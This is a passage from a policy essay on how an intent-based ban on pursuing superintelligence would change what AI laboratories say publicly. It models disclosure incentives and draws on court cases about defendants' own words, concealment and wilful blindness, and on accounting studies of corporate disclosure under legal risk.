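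Prosecutors would lose most of what they hoped to gain from stated aims. Using a pursuing firm's stated aim as evidence raises the chance of proving a true violation by 0.2. This evidentiary gain averages 0.16 per pursuing firm when 80% of them state their aims, and 0.02 when only 10% do. A legislature that expected firms to keep talking as before would count on 26 convictions among the 100 pursuing firms. It would get 12, including ten that didn't require any statements.

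After the ban, only firms whose benefit from speaking exceeds their legal cost still claim the aim, but outsiders cannot see either amount. Bertomeu and colleagues assume that each firm knows its own cost of disclosure, which includes the risk of litigation, while investors can only guess at it. A silent firm may therefore be hiding a forbidden project or just following cautious legal advice.

### Test results and warnings

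A company can hardly fail to know its own aim, even if it hides it, but it can avoid learning how dangerous its model is by not testing it. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked when the law gives people good reason to learn about the risks they create. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, summarise the answer. Strict liability gives people the right incentive. Under negligence (liability for failing to take due care), the result depends on the details of the rule, including whether the court considers the decision to become informed as well as the care taken.

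In this analysis, strict liability gives injurers a reason to find out how bad an accident could be, because they will have to pay for any that happens. A strict limit on computing power doesn't have the same effect. It gives a company no legal reason to test its model or to avoid testing it, because the result can't affect the company's liability.

If a recklessness rule requires awareness of the risk, a company may prefer not to run a test whose result could help convict it. The British draft reduces this temptation by also punishing a failure to consider the risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle add that insurance can give a company another reason to stay ignorant, because a company that has not found out whether its activity is dangerous can insure against the possibility. They exclude non-monetary penalties, which nobody can insure against, so this reason would not apply to a prison sentence.

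A company that finds something dangerous may have a commercial reason to keep quiet as well as a legal one. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can prove its own system has a dangerous capability. Publishing a warning lets outsiders patch the software at risk, but a competitor may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. The laboratory warns only if its gain from warning, again called b, exceeds the cost of preparing the report plus the expected loss from the competitor's reaction. An advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose, so it warns less often.

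A numerical example consistent with Ding's assumptions shows how large the difference can be. Suppose b is 1.4, the reporting cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 4, and a competitor's acceleration lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 2 and a less advanced one's by 1. Advanced laboratories make 60% of the dangerous findings, and accelerating is worthwhile for the competitor if there is at least a 40% chance that the warning came from one of them. The competitor then accelerates after half of all warnings. Advanced laboratories, whose warnings would give the public the most information about the frontier, publish only 10% of their findings, while the others publish 22.5%.

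Ding does not model legal liability, but if a warning also increased the chance of conviction, the effect would be the same as reducing b. Halving b in the example would halve the number of warnings from both kinds of laboratory, and the competitor would speed up only half as often after each one. Defenders would lose some warnings but benefit from the slower race. Ding shows that if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would harm both firms, its warnings reduce the total risk even after counting the competitor's faster research. A law that silenced those warnings completely would therefore make an accident more likely, though a law that only discouraged them might not. Warnings are also not guaranteed to reduce the total risk if the laboratory receives an outside reward for them, such as a subsidy.

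### Recruiting, fundraising and coordination

Defenders of a ban can reply that companies have to tell people what they are building. If so, b is large and might well exceed $1 billion for a company the size of the one in the example. If that company were raising $20 billion, b would reach $1 billion if the statement improved its terms by 5%, which is not absurd if investors are paying mainly for its ambitions.

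However, b includes only what a public statement adds to a private one. A founder can describe the goal to an investor privately, and engineers can coordinate through internal documents. Prosecutors might eventually obtain those documents, but until then neither the public nor a regulator deciding where to send inspectors would see them. The need to coordinate therefore does more to preserve evidence for a trial than to keep outsiders informed.

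A public statement would probably also benefit a firm less once the ban was in force. In the example, an investor looking for an ambitious company would have put the chance that a silent firm was pursuing superintelligence at 18% before the ban. Afterwards the investor would put it at 49%, because every firm's lawyers would have recommended silence. An ambitious firm would then lose much less by saying nothing. Each firm that goes quiet for legal reasons slightly reduces what the others lose by staying silent, so a modest legal risk could silence firms that would have kept speaking if their rivals had.

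A start-up with a turnover of $50 million, by contrast, would face a 10% fine of only $5 million, so speaking would cost it $1 million in expectation. It might easily raise more than that by announcing a grand ambition. If the penalty were only a percentage of turnover, the speaking condition would predict that start-ups state their aims and very large firms don't. The British draft's alternative maximum of £18 million and its forfeiture of models would narrow this difference. The "corporate death penalty" in the American bill could change the calculation much more. With the same probabilities, the threat of dissolution would put the expected cost of speaking at $100 billion for a company worth $500 billion, which is likely more than any mission statement is worth.

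### Statements already on record

Defenders are right that silence is less useful to a company that has announced its aim for years, because it cannot take the announcements back. Suppose those announcements give prosecutors a 25% chance of conviction even if the company stops talking about its aim, and a new statement would raise the chance to 30%. Going quiet would then save the company only $250 million in expected fines, so it might reasonably keep talking.

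But the same record costs the company $1.25 billion in expected fines, while a newcomer doing identical work with no record expects to lose $0.5 billion. The open developer cannot remove this disadvantage by changing its behaviour. Founders who expected a ban would also have reason to stop making such statements before it passed, perhaps while the bill was still in committee. As the old statements became weaker evidence of the company's current aims, p₀ would move back towards 10% and the company would gain more by saying nothing new.

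### If the ban stops the work

A company's silence misleads nobody if it isn't pursuing superintelligence. The calculation with 200 firms assumed that half of them would keep pursuing it after the ban, which is an odd assumption for a supporter of the ban to accept.

If instead 80 of the 100 pursuing firms give up, 20 firms are still pursuing superintelligence and 180 are not. With the same rates of speaking as before, 18 of the 189 silent firms are pursuing it. That share is about 10%, down from 18% before the ban, so a regulator has less reason to worry about a silent firm. The share would stay at 18% if about 62 firms gave up, and would rise if fewer did.

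This reply is good, but it relies on the authorities being able to catch quiet firms. A firm that can choose silence will continue if the work is worth more to it than p₀F, so deterring it requires evidence other than its public statements. Authorities who have such evidence need the statements less, but without it most firms will carry on quietly and the original calculation is closer to the truth. The firms that continue are also likely to be those with the most to gain from the work or the best means of hiding it.

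### Prison changes the sums

Unlike a company's fine, which shareholders pay, a prison sentence falls on the executive. If an executive would give up $200 million to avoid prison, then with the same chances of conviction, making the announcement has an expected personal cost equivalent to $40 million. Few executives would gain that much personally from a mission statement. Continuing the work silently still has an expected cost equivalent to $20 million. Personal penalties would therefore persuade some people to stop and make the others more secretive.

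They would also give employees a stronger reason to report their employer. If 300 people know the real aim and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them will is 78%. For a team of ten, it is about 5%. A large laboratory would then gain less from public silence than a small one, because somebody would probably expose its aim anyway. Real employees do not decide independently, and a company can choose loyal ones or tell most of its staff very little, so 78% may be far too high, though secrecy surely gets harder as more people need to know.

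### The assumptions that decide the result

The argument depends mostly on the gap between p₁ and p₀, which better inspection could narrow. If p₀ is 10% and p₁ is 30%, a statement would secure a conviction in two-ninths of the cases where the other evidence failed. If better inspection raised p₀ to 50% and that fraction stayed the same, p₁ would be about 61%. The cost of speaking would fall from $1 billion to about $560 million. The quiet rival's expected fine would be $2.5 billion and the open company's about $3.1 billion, which is about 1.2 times as much, down from three times.

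This calculation treats the statement and the inspection as separate sources of evidence. If inspectors need the statement to justify entering the building, as they might under the British draft, the gap could stay wide however skilled they are, because they would inspect only the open company.

The fall in the reliability of claims, from 0.89 to 0.67, depends on a less obvious assumption, that firms pursuing the aim cut back their claims more than other firms do. In the example, the number of pursuing firms that claim the aim falls by seven-eighths, while the number of other firms that claim it falls by only half. That would make sense if firms with nothing to hide were less afraid of prosecution. But if the other firms' claims also fell by seven-eighths, a firm that claimed the aim would be as likely to be pursuing it as before. A silent firm would still have a 48% chance of pursuing it,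 so the loss of information about silent firms does not depend on this assumption.

The result also assumes that a company cannot be punished for its silence. If it faced a 25% chance of a $2 billion penalty for concealing its aim, silence would cost it an extra $500 million in expectation, and b would have to exceed only $500 million instead of $1 billion. *Damages and Materiality* (2024), which follows a firm's voluntary disclosures over time, finds that when the firm's share of liability rises, it discloses less during a phase when it shares little news, but that phase ends sooner, so more liability does not always mean less disclosure.

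## Court records: what a defendant's own words prove, and how firms learn to avoid them

Those calculations depend on how much a stated aim adds to the chance of conviction, which nobody can measure for a law that doesn't exist. But American courts have dealt for decades with defendants who wrote or said what they were trying to do. In some cases the words proved much of the prosecutor's case, and in others they made little difference. In several, the defendant had learned beforehand what not to write.

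### Why courts admit a stated aim

The rule against hearsay usually bars American courts from accepting an out-of-court statement as proof of what it asserts, because the other side had no chance to question the speaker. The Federal Rules of Evidence exempt a party's own statements when its opponent offers them, because a party has no need to cross-examine itself and can call witnesses to explain what it meant. The exemption also covers what employees say about their work while they hold the job, so a prosecutor could use an engineer's chat message, as well as the founder's essays, against a laboratory.

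A declared intention can help to prove what somebody did as well as why they did it. Manne and Williamson, in *Hot Docs vs. Cold Economics* (2005), describe the Hillmon doctrine, named after an 1892 Supreme Court case, under which a court may hear a person's statement of a plan as evidence that they later carried it out. If a laboratory announced that it would automate its research and its activity logs were incomplete, the announcement could help to prove that it had done so. A company could also offer an honest record of a more modest plan in its defence, which it could not do if it had written nothing down.

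The constitutional question is whether using speech in this way punishes people for what they say. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993). In October 1989 Todd Mitchell, who was black, urged a group of young men in Kenosha, Wisconsin, to attack a white boy walking past, and they beat him into a coma that lasted four days. The maximum sentence for the offence was normally two years in prison, but a state law raised it to seven if the attacker chose the victim because of race. Mitchell received four years.

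Wisconsin's highest court struck the law down. It reasoned that prosecutors would often have to prove motive by quoting things the defendant had said earlier, and that people who feared this would stop speaking freely. This is the argument from candor in another setting, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected it. The Court held that the First Amendment allows prosecutors to use a defendant's earlier statements to prove motive or intent. It relied on a 1947 treason case against a man who had helped his son, a German agent. The man claimed he had acted as a father, but prosecutors used his earlier conversations praising Hitler to show that he had acted out of loyalty to Germany.

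The Supreme Court had limited this kind of evidence in an earlier case, *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992). Prosecutors had told a sentencing jury that a murderer belonged to a white supremacist prison gang, and the Court held that this violated his rights because the evidence proved only his abstract beliefs. An essay arguing that superintelligence would be good for humanity might be just as abstract if nothing connected it to a project, but a plan for the next training run would not be. When it decided Mitchell's case, the Court also distinguished it from one in which a city had banned certain hateful messages outright. A ban that made the statement itself part of the offence, like TsviBT's idea of outlawing job descriptions that mention AGI, would look uncomfortably like the city's ban.

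Mitchell's case therefore gives defenders of an intent-based ban good authority for using stated aims as evidence, but it does much less to show that companies would keep stating them. The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the fear of silence as "too speculative" because it depended on a citizen hiding bigoted opinions in case he later committed a serious crime. An AI laboratory's silence is easier to foresee, because the laboratory would be talking about its current work, its lawyers would have read the statute, and the work might be legal apart from its purpose.

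### Two mergers and the emails behind them

Merger cases show more clearly how much a company's own words matter as evidence, because everybody agrees on what the company did. Bazaarvoice, which sold software for publishing customer reviews on retailers' websites, bought its closest rival, PowerReviews, in 2012. Before the deal, its executives had written that the purchase would eliminate their main competitor and relieve the pressure on prices. At trial, the company said the market had many competitors. William Orrick, a federal judge in California, believed the earlier documents and ruled the purchase unlawful in January 2014.

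The documents were persuasive partly because other evidence agreed with them. The judge also considered market shares, and retailers had been playing the two firms off against each other to get discounts. But the executives knew better than any outside expert who was taking their sales, and they had said so before they had any reason to distort it. An AI laboratory's internal plans could be similarly persuasive evidence of a training run's purpose.

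The Federal Trade Commission, an American competition agency, lost its case against Meta despite having equally frank material. It alleged that Meta, then called Facebook, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to get rid of competitors. Its complaint quoted a 2008 remark by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "It is better to buy than compete", according to NewsNation's *Meta prevails in historic FTC antitrust case*. At the trial in 2025, the agency's lawyer repeatedly confronted Zuckerberg with old emails. He answered that he wrote them early in his thinking about the purchase and that they did not capture his full interest in Instagram, Virginia Business reported.

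Judge James Boasberg never had to decide whether to believe this, because he found that Meta had no current monopoly. His opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) explains that the agency had to prove both that Meta held a monopoly and that it kept the monopoly by means other than competing on merit. The emails bore on the second requirement. The statute allows this kind of injunction only against a current or imminent violation, so the monopoly had to exist at the time of the judgment. By then Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest on videos from strangers, for which TikTok and YouTube were close substitutes.

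The case shows that an email about purpose, however damning, can't make up for a missing legal element, not that judges distrust frank emails. Under the American superintelligence bill, a prosecutor who charged a company with building a prohibited system would still have to prove what the system could do, and couldn't rely on the company's ambition instead. A charge of attempting to build one would depend much more on that ambition. The timing rule also matters, since many of the declarations now on record would predate the ban.

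Some of Meta's own documents helped its case. The agency argued that falling scores in user surveys proved Meta's apps had gotten worse. A Meta executive testified that the surveys mostly measured the company's reputation, and an internal presentation from 2020 supported this testimony by describing them as measuring "our brand's standing." The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that explanation. Ordinary business records can be convincing because they weren't written for a judge, and a company that purges its files also loses the records that would help it.

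### The objection from two judges

Frank Easterbrook and Richard Posner, two American judges who were also antitrust scholars, made some of the best-known criticisms of intent evidence. Their objections differ, though people often conflate them, and one applies more strongly to a superintelligence ban than the other.

In *A.A. Poultry Farms, Inc. v. Rose Acre Farms, Inc.*, seven egg processors accused a fast-growing rival, Rose Acre, of predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss to drive out competitors and then charging monopoly prices. Rose Acre's president had told one of them, "We are going to run you out of the egg business." The jury awarded $9.3 million, which the law tripled to $27.9 million, more than Rose Acre was worth. The trial judge set the verdict aside, and the appeals court agreed (Easterbrook, 1989).

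Easterbrook's first reason was that the threat proved nothing. Every firm that cuts its prices wants its rivals' customers, so a jury can't use hostility to distinguish predation from the hard competition that benefits shoppers. Rose Acre's treasurer had also testified that the company's costs had nothing to do with its prices. The plaintiffs treated this as decisive evidence, but Easterbrook wrote that to an economist it suggested the firm was accepting the market price, like a competitor rather than a monopolist. He also objected to the expense of having lawyers search company records for phrases that would sound bad when read aloud. Whatever Rose Acre wanted, so many firms were expanding that it could never have raised its prices later.

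The court held that intent is neither a basis for liability nor a ground for inferring one in a predatory pricing case under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. The ruling is narrow, and Easterbrook conceded that Supreme Court precedent still allowed evidence of intent under a second statute, on price discrimination. Rose Acre won that part of the case because the plaintiffs had not proved any discrimination. The economists Comanor and Frech, in *Predatory Pricing and the Meaning of Intent* (1993), accepted that intent to harm rivals is hard to tell from intent to compete, but noted that the ruling went further than that.

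In the second edition of *Antitrust Law* (2001), in a passage that Manne and Williamson quote, Posner objected that the availability of evidence of bad intent is often "a function of luck and of the defendant's legal sophistication" and does not reflect what actually happened. An appeals court had made a similar point in 1983, in *Barry Wright v. ITT Grinnell*: "The knowledgeable firm will simply refrain from overt description."

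Easterbrook's objection is the weaker of the two when applied to a ban on pursuing superintelligence. The prosecutor of a purpose offence has to prove intent itself, whereas in predatory pricing intent was only a clue to an economic effect. The statement "we are building superintelligence" is also much less ambiguous than an egg producer's boast. Manne and Williamson, who want courts to exclude most such documents from antitrust cases, accept that a murder suspect's intention to kill is relevant evidence. They distinguish proving that somebody carried out a specific intended act from proving what effect a business practice had.

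Some ambiguity remains, though. Manne and Williamson point out that managers may claim to dominate a market because the claim is useful to them, and suggest that some exaggerate to keep investors. A start-up that announces plans to build superintelligence may be exaggerating to raise money. If the question is what a model could do once trained, its makers may also be poor forecasters.

Posner's point applies in full, because companies can learn to avoid incriminating words under any law that makes purpose matter. Manne and Williamson concede that catching only the careless might be tolerable if the evidence against them were reliable, and a defender of the ban could use this to argue that convicting some guilty firms is better than convicting none. But here the careless firms would include the candid ones, and a quiet rival could take over their customers and staff. Manne and Williamson also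 warn that companies will stop writing valuable internal analyses, which at an AI laboratory could include engineers' memos about what worries them in the next model.

Other antitrust scholars defend evidence of intent, and Manne and Williamson report their arguments fairly. Marina Lao thinks nobody is likely to know a practice's probable effects better than the firm engaged in it. Spencer Weber Waller argues that large companies spend too much on strategic planning for anyone to dismiss the plans as talk. If Waller is right, such a company can't easily stop writing plans down, and its lawyers can only influence how it words them.

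Court records show lawyers doing this, and sometimes going further. They can't show how common it is, because a company that hides its purpose well enough may never be sued. They are most useful for showing how the avoidance works and whether courts can get around it.

### Google's vocabulary and its missing chats

Google is the best-documented example. In a March 2011 training presentation, it told search employees to avoid writing about "market share" or "dominance" and to avoid metaphors of war and sport. It also set its internal chat system to delete many messages after 24 hours unless someone turned the history on. When a lawsuit required the company to keep relevant records, it left employees to decide which conversations to save. It did not start automatically saving the chats of all employees under such a duty until February 2023.

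Three federal judges had to decide how to respond to the missing messages. In San Francisco, James Donato heard a lawsuit over Google's app store brought by Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. In March 2023 he found that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the litigation, and that some employees had deliberately moved sensitive discussions into chats that would be deleted. He later told the jury that it could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google. The jury found for Epic in December 2023, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025. Juries don't give reasons, and this one had also seen a great deal of evidence about Google's contracts with developers and phone makers, so nobody knows whether the inference made a difference.

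Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024, in the government's search case, that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In his opinion he quoted the 2011 training and expressed dismay at how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. He was not surprised that the case lacked the blunt messages that had featured in earlier monopoly trials, such as the one against Microsoft. He imposed no sanction, because the ones the government wanted would not have changed the result. Google's market share and its contracts were enough to prove the violation. Under those contracts, it paid Apple and others more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine.

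Leonie Brinkema took a similar position in the advertising case in April 2025. She wrote that Google's handling of evidence might well deserve sanctions, but she did not need to infer anything from the missing documents because she had already found the company liable from the testimony and surviving documents.

Google clearly changed what its employees wrote and how long it kept what they wrote. There is no sign that its business conduct changed too, since the search contracts central to Mehta's ruling continued for years after the training. The courts could decide the cases without the missing statements because they could read the contracts, and only Donato's jury was invited to infer anything from the concealment.

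That recovery would be harder under an intent-based ban. To prove monopolisation, the government must show only that a company had a monopoly and deliberately did the things that preserved it, not that it set out to create one. Mehta could therefore treat the lost chats as unimportant. A prosecutor who had to prove that a laboratory was aiming at superintelligence might be unable to do so without such chats. Other companies' lawyers will also have noticed that Google was criticised for the missing messages in the search case but not penalised.

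### "Not for human consumption"

Sellers of synthetic drugs use the simplest form of relabelling, which is to change the words on the packet. Chemists can alter an illegal drug slightly so that it is no longer on the official list. In 1986 Congress responded with a law on "analogues", chemicals substantially similar to listed drugs. Under the U.S. Code's *Treatment of controlled substance analogues*, an analogue counts as one of the most strictly controlled drugs "to the extent intended for human consumption". Sellers then began to print on their products that they were not intended for human consumption.

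Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts" called Alpha, No Speed and Up. They were labeled as not for human consumption or as free of forbidden compounds, but McFadden compared them to cocaine and methamphetamine, according to publicdefenders.us. Police in Charlottesville, Virginia, began investigating in July 2011, according to the Fourth Circuit (2016), and a jury convicted him.

A cocaine seller can lie to the police on the label, but customers still have to find out what they are buying. An AI company that relabels its work has the same problem with engineers and investors, who need to know what they are joining or paying for. But the conversations in which they learn this are private, and the authorities have to obtain them.

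In June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in McFadden's appeal that the government must prove the defendant knew he was dealing with a regulated substance, according to SCOTUSblog's *McFadden v. United States*. The government can do this by showing either that he knew the substance was illegal or that he knew the chemical features and effects that made it illegal. Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion adds that a jury can infer knowledge from circumstantial evidence, including a defendant's concealment of his activities and evasive behaviour towards the police, so prosecutors can use the label that was meant to protect the seller as evidence of what he knew.

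The trial judge in McFadden's case had described the required knowledge wrongly, so the case went back to the appeals court, which asked whether the mistake could have affected the verdict. The court upheld six of the nine convictions. On the other three, the South Carolina Law Review reports, the evidence allowed a jury to find that McFadden knew federal law regulated the product, but did not compel that finding. He was selling the same kind of goods each time, and the results differed because of what the government could show about his knowledge.

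The Fifth Circuit had a similar case involving synthetic marijuana and a chain of smoke shops. A defendant named Stanford had been convicted of conspiring to distribute an analogue, but the court reversed that conviction because the trial judge had not required proof that Stanford knew what the substance was. It upheld his other convictions, including one for conspiracy under the laws against misbranded drugs, which forbid false or misleading labels. Prosecutors could punish the mislabelling under those laws without proving everything the analogue law required. The British and American superintelligence proposals might be stronger with a similar offence, since a prosecutor who could not prove that a developer had the forbidden aim might still prove that it had given a false description.

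In October 2018 Congress limited what such a label can prove. Evidence that the seller did not market a product for human consumption is no longer enough, by itself, to show that people weren't meant to consume it. A court may now consider how the seller advertised the product, whether it works for its supposed purpose, whether it costs far more than the genuine product, and whether somebody made or sold it "with the intent to avoid the provisions of existing drug laws".

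The cleverest of these tests compares prices. If ordinary bath salts cost $5 and a tiny packet of McFadden's kind costs $30, the buyer probably doesn't plan to use it in a bath. A court could similarly ask why a laboratory that said it was making an office assistant was spending ten times what any office assistant could earn back. The court would need to be careful, because many honest technology companies also spend far more than they can justify.

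In the drug cases, sellers changed the words on the packet and kept selling. Courts fairly often worked out the purpose from what sellers told customers and from other circumstances, but Congress took 32 years to state in law that the label doesn't settle what the seller intended. Courts also had a large advantage because police could buy a packet and have a chemist identify the substance, whatever the seller's intentions. Nobody can yet run a comparable test on the early stages of a project to build superintelligence.

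### Engineers who are told not to read

Patent law has led companies to avoid knowing things as well as saying them. American courts can award up to three times the normal damages for patent infringement, but they usually increase damages only when the infringement was deliberate. A company that never heard of a patent can't have infringed it deliberately. Companies therefore advised their engineers not to read patents, according to *Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game* (2003), by the lawyers Mark Lemley and Ragesh Tangri. Patents exist partly so that others can learn from published inventions, and the penalty discouraged the people best able to do so.

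Not reading patents is worse than scrubbing documents in one respect, because it leaves the firm itself ignorant of whether it is infringing. The firm may also infringe more often, since none of its engineers are looking for a way round the patents. A laboratory that skipped a test for dangerous capabilities, so that no result could count against it, would be making the same choice with much more at stake.

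Courts have tried more than once to fix the rule. From 2007, a patent owner seeking extra damages first had to show that the infringer had acted despite an objectively high likelihood of infringing a valid patent. That made reading patents less risky. But according to Mintz's *Supreme Court Makes It Harder for Willful Infringers to Escape Punishment* (2016), it also meant that infringers who had deliberately set out to take someone's ideas could avoid extra damages if their lawyers later came up with a reasonable defence, even one that failed.

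*Halo Electronics, Inc. v. Pulse Electronics, Inc.* (Roberts, 2016), a unanimous Supreme Court decision, stopped infringers from being excused by a defence their lawyers thought of later. Judges should now assess how blameworthy infringers were by what they knew when they acted. One of the two disputes before the court involved a medical device maker that had all but told its designers to copy a competitor's product. The lesson for an intent-based ban is that a court can refuse to accept an innocent purpose that a company's lawyers invented after the charge. But the ruling also made actual knowledge more important, so it did not reassure engineers who were unsure whether to read a patent. Justice Stephen Breyer tried to limit this effect in a separate opinion, writing that knowing about a patent should not by itself lead to extra damages.

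The other response has been to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a French firm's deep fryer, choosing one sold in Hong Kong that carried no American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court upheld the jury's verdict against the company. It explained that a person counts as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly likely to be true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. In *Motiva Patents v. Sony* (2019), a federal judge in Texas applied this rule to the advice that Lemley and Tangri had described. He held that a company's policy of telling employees not to read other people's patents could support a claim of wilful blindness.

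The policy alone will rarely prove guilt, because it has innocent explanations. Millions of patents exist, most are irrelevant to any given product, and reading them takes time an engineer could spend on the product. The fryer case was easier because the company had taken specific steps to keep information about one particular machine from its own lawyer.

### When everyone conceals

A court can infer less from concealment when more innocent firms do the same thing. Suppose a judge initially thinks a laboratory is as likely to be pursuing superintelligence as not, and then learns that its managers use disappearing messages. To use invented figures, if 90% of laboratories pursuing superintelligence use them and only 20% of the others do, the probability rises from 50% to 82%. If routine legal advice has raised the share among the others to 80%, the probability rises only to 53%.

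Instructions about vocabulary are especially hard to interpret. Google could say it wanted to stop employees from using legal terms they didn't understand, and an honest company might well give the same advice. A laboratory that told its staff never to write "superintelligence" could make the same argument. A private message explaining that a replacement term was meant to fool the regulator would be much stronger evidence, but trained employees don't send messages like that. A legal duty to keep records would make missing messages stronger evidence against a laboratory, because an innocent one would then have a reason to save them.

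The inference would also have to meet a higher standard in a criminal trial. Donato's jury was deciding a civil case, in which Epic only had to show that its account was more likely true than not. A criminal jury must be convinced of an executive's guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and 82% is unlikely to be enough, so it would want evidence of what the laboratory had done.

A very large training run leaves computing records and a finished system that could supply that evidence, much as the contracts did in Google's case. A small team's experiments might not leave enough to do so. If the team had also been careful about what it wrote, the prosecutor's best remaining source would probably be someone who had worked on the experiments.

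## Studies of company disclosure when legal risk changes

Accounting researchers have looked for this kind of caution in what thousands of American companies say, mostly by counting their earnings forecasts. A manager who expects profits to rise next year can tell investors now or wait for the results to show it. Investors may sue if a forecast turns out wrong. So when a new statute or court ruling makes such suits easier or harder to bring, researchers can check whether managers issue more or fewer forecasts.

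Several researchers found that companies say less when the legal risk is higher, while several others, using methods about as good, found that they say more. Much of the disagreement seems to come from what exactly the law punishes, and how much the studies can tell us about a ban on superintelligence depends on that too.

### After a lawsuit

The most direct evidence that legal trouble makes companies quieter comes from companies that have recently been sued. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2008) examines the firms sued in 827 class actions over disclosure, filed between 1996 and 2005. In a class action, a few investors sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. After the lawsuits, the firms were less likely to forecast their earnings or hold a conference call about them. When they did make forecasts, they looked less far ahead, were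 less likely to give a number, and gave wider ranges.

Investors lost useful information. The managers' forecasts were as accurate as they had been in the year before the period at issue in the lawsuit, but the firms' results now surprised the market more, and share prices moved further when the results came out. This supports the third premise of the argument from candor, that outsiders lose something useful when firms change their words.

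This evidence is limited because companies facing class actions are not typical. They have usually just disappointed their investors badly, and their managers might have forecast less even if nobody had sued. Rogers and Van Buskirk controlled for changes of chief executive, investors' demand for information and trends across the economy, but nobody can observe the same firms without the lawsuit. A published comment, *Discussion of ‘shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior’* (2009), accepts that the fall in disclosure looks robust but questions what can be learned from it.

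The managers seem to have concluded that talking had got them into trouble. *The Risks of Disclosure* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015), by Joshua Cutler, Angela Davis and Kyle Peterson, offers some support for this. Since the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors have had to identify each misleading statement and give strong grounds for thinking that the company meant to deceive before they can demand its internal documents. If they fail, a judge dismisses the suit, and nearly all the surviving suits end in a settlement. The more press releases and conference calls a defendant had during the period covered by the suit, the more likely the suit was to survive. There was no significant relationship in suits from before the Act.

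This is the closest evidence in the accounting literature on the gap between p₀ and p₁ in the speaking condition, because it concerns how much a company's own words add to its chance of losing. But it is only a correlation among firms that investors had already chosen to sue. Companies with worse problems to hide may also issue more press releases, in which case the problems, rather than the press releases, would explain why the judge let the case proceed.

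Field, Lowry and Shu (2005), in *Does disclosure deter or trigger litigation?*, addressed a related problem. A company expecting terrible results has more reason to warn investors and is more likely to be sued, so warnings and lawsuits will appear together even if warnings never cause lawsuits. They used simultaneous equations to estimate both the effect of disclosure on lawsuits and the effect of lawsuit risk on disclosure. They found no evidence that disclosure triggers lawsuits, and some evidence that it deters certain kinds. This finding and that of Cutler and his co-authors can both be right, because Field and colleagues studied which companies get sued, while Cutler and his co-authors studied which suits succeed.

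Douglas Skinner, an accounting professor, argued in 1994 that managers release bad news early to prevent lawsuits. Investors usually sue after a sudden fall in the share price, complaining that managers knew what was coming. If the company warns them, the later fall is smaller, and so are the damages. In *Do the SEC's Safe Harbor Provisions Encourage Forward-Looking Disclosures?* (1995), Skinner described the opposite effect, in which fear of liability often stops managers from issuing earnings forecasts. Both effects can occur because bad news about the current quarter will come out within weeks whatever the manager does, whereas nobody can sue over a forecast for next year that the manager never made.

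### Less risk and more forecasts

The 1995 law also created a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability for certain statements about the future, usually if the statements come with meaningful warnings. Congress wanted managers to tell investors more about their companies' plans. Critics expected managers to use the protection to talk up their shares.

Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information*, studied 523 computer hardware, software and drug companies. After the law passed, more of them issued forecasts of earnings and sales, and the average number of forecasts rose significantly. The increase was larger at firms that had faced a greater risk of lawsuits, as one would expect if the law's safe harbour caused it. The forecasts did not become less accurate or more biased.

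Newswise (1998) described an early version of the same research, which covered 547 firms and 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996. The forecasts managers added were mostly good news about the distant future or bad news about the near future. Managers also gave more detail, such as narrower ranges for expected earnings. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator that administered the law, had not seen this change when it reported a year earlier that the law had done little to improve disclosure.

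The comparison covers only one year before the law and one year after it, in a few fast-growing industries, and technology companies went through many other changes between 1994 and 1996. The difference between high-risk and low-risk firms is the best answer to this objection, but it is incomplete because the riskiest firms may also have been those whose prospects were changing fastest.

A later study at a Hong Kong university, summarised in HKUST (2022), supports the same conclusion. After a rule required companies to list the risks they faced, those that had not done so before became more willing to make general statements about the future. They had to write the warnings anyway, so they could rely on the safe harbour with little extra effort.

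*Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) has a better comparison, because the law it examines changed in different states at different times. That law governs derivative lawsuits, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf, for instance over illegal activity or self-dealing. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 American states began to require shareholders to ask the board of directors before suing. The directors are usually among the people the shareholders want to sue, so they refuse, and judges tend to accept the refusal. Earlier research found that these laws cut the number of derivative suits by a third.

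Bourveau and colleagues compared changes in disclosure at firms incorporated in the states that passed such a law with changes over the same years at firms incorporated elsewhere. Their forecast data cover 1998 to 2007 and contain 30,873 firm-years (one company in one year). Disclosure rose by every measure. The discussion of results in annual reports became 6.67% longer, and a measure of voluntary filings with the regulator rose by 7.76%.

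The reported 12.13% increase in forecasts is measured on a logarithmic scale, after adding one to each firm's yearly count because many companies make no forecasts. For a firm at the sample average of about 0.8 forecasts a year, this works out to 28.59% more forecasts, or about one more every four years.

Forecasts of good and bad news increased in similar proportions, and forecasts became more precise. If managers had merely used their lower legal risk to boast, only the good news would have increased. Disclosure hadn't started to rise in these states before the laws passed, so an existing trend does not explain the result.

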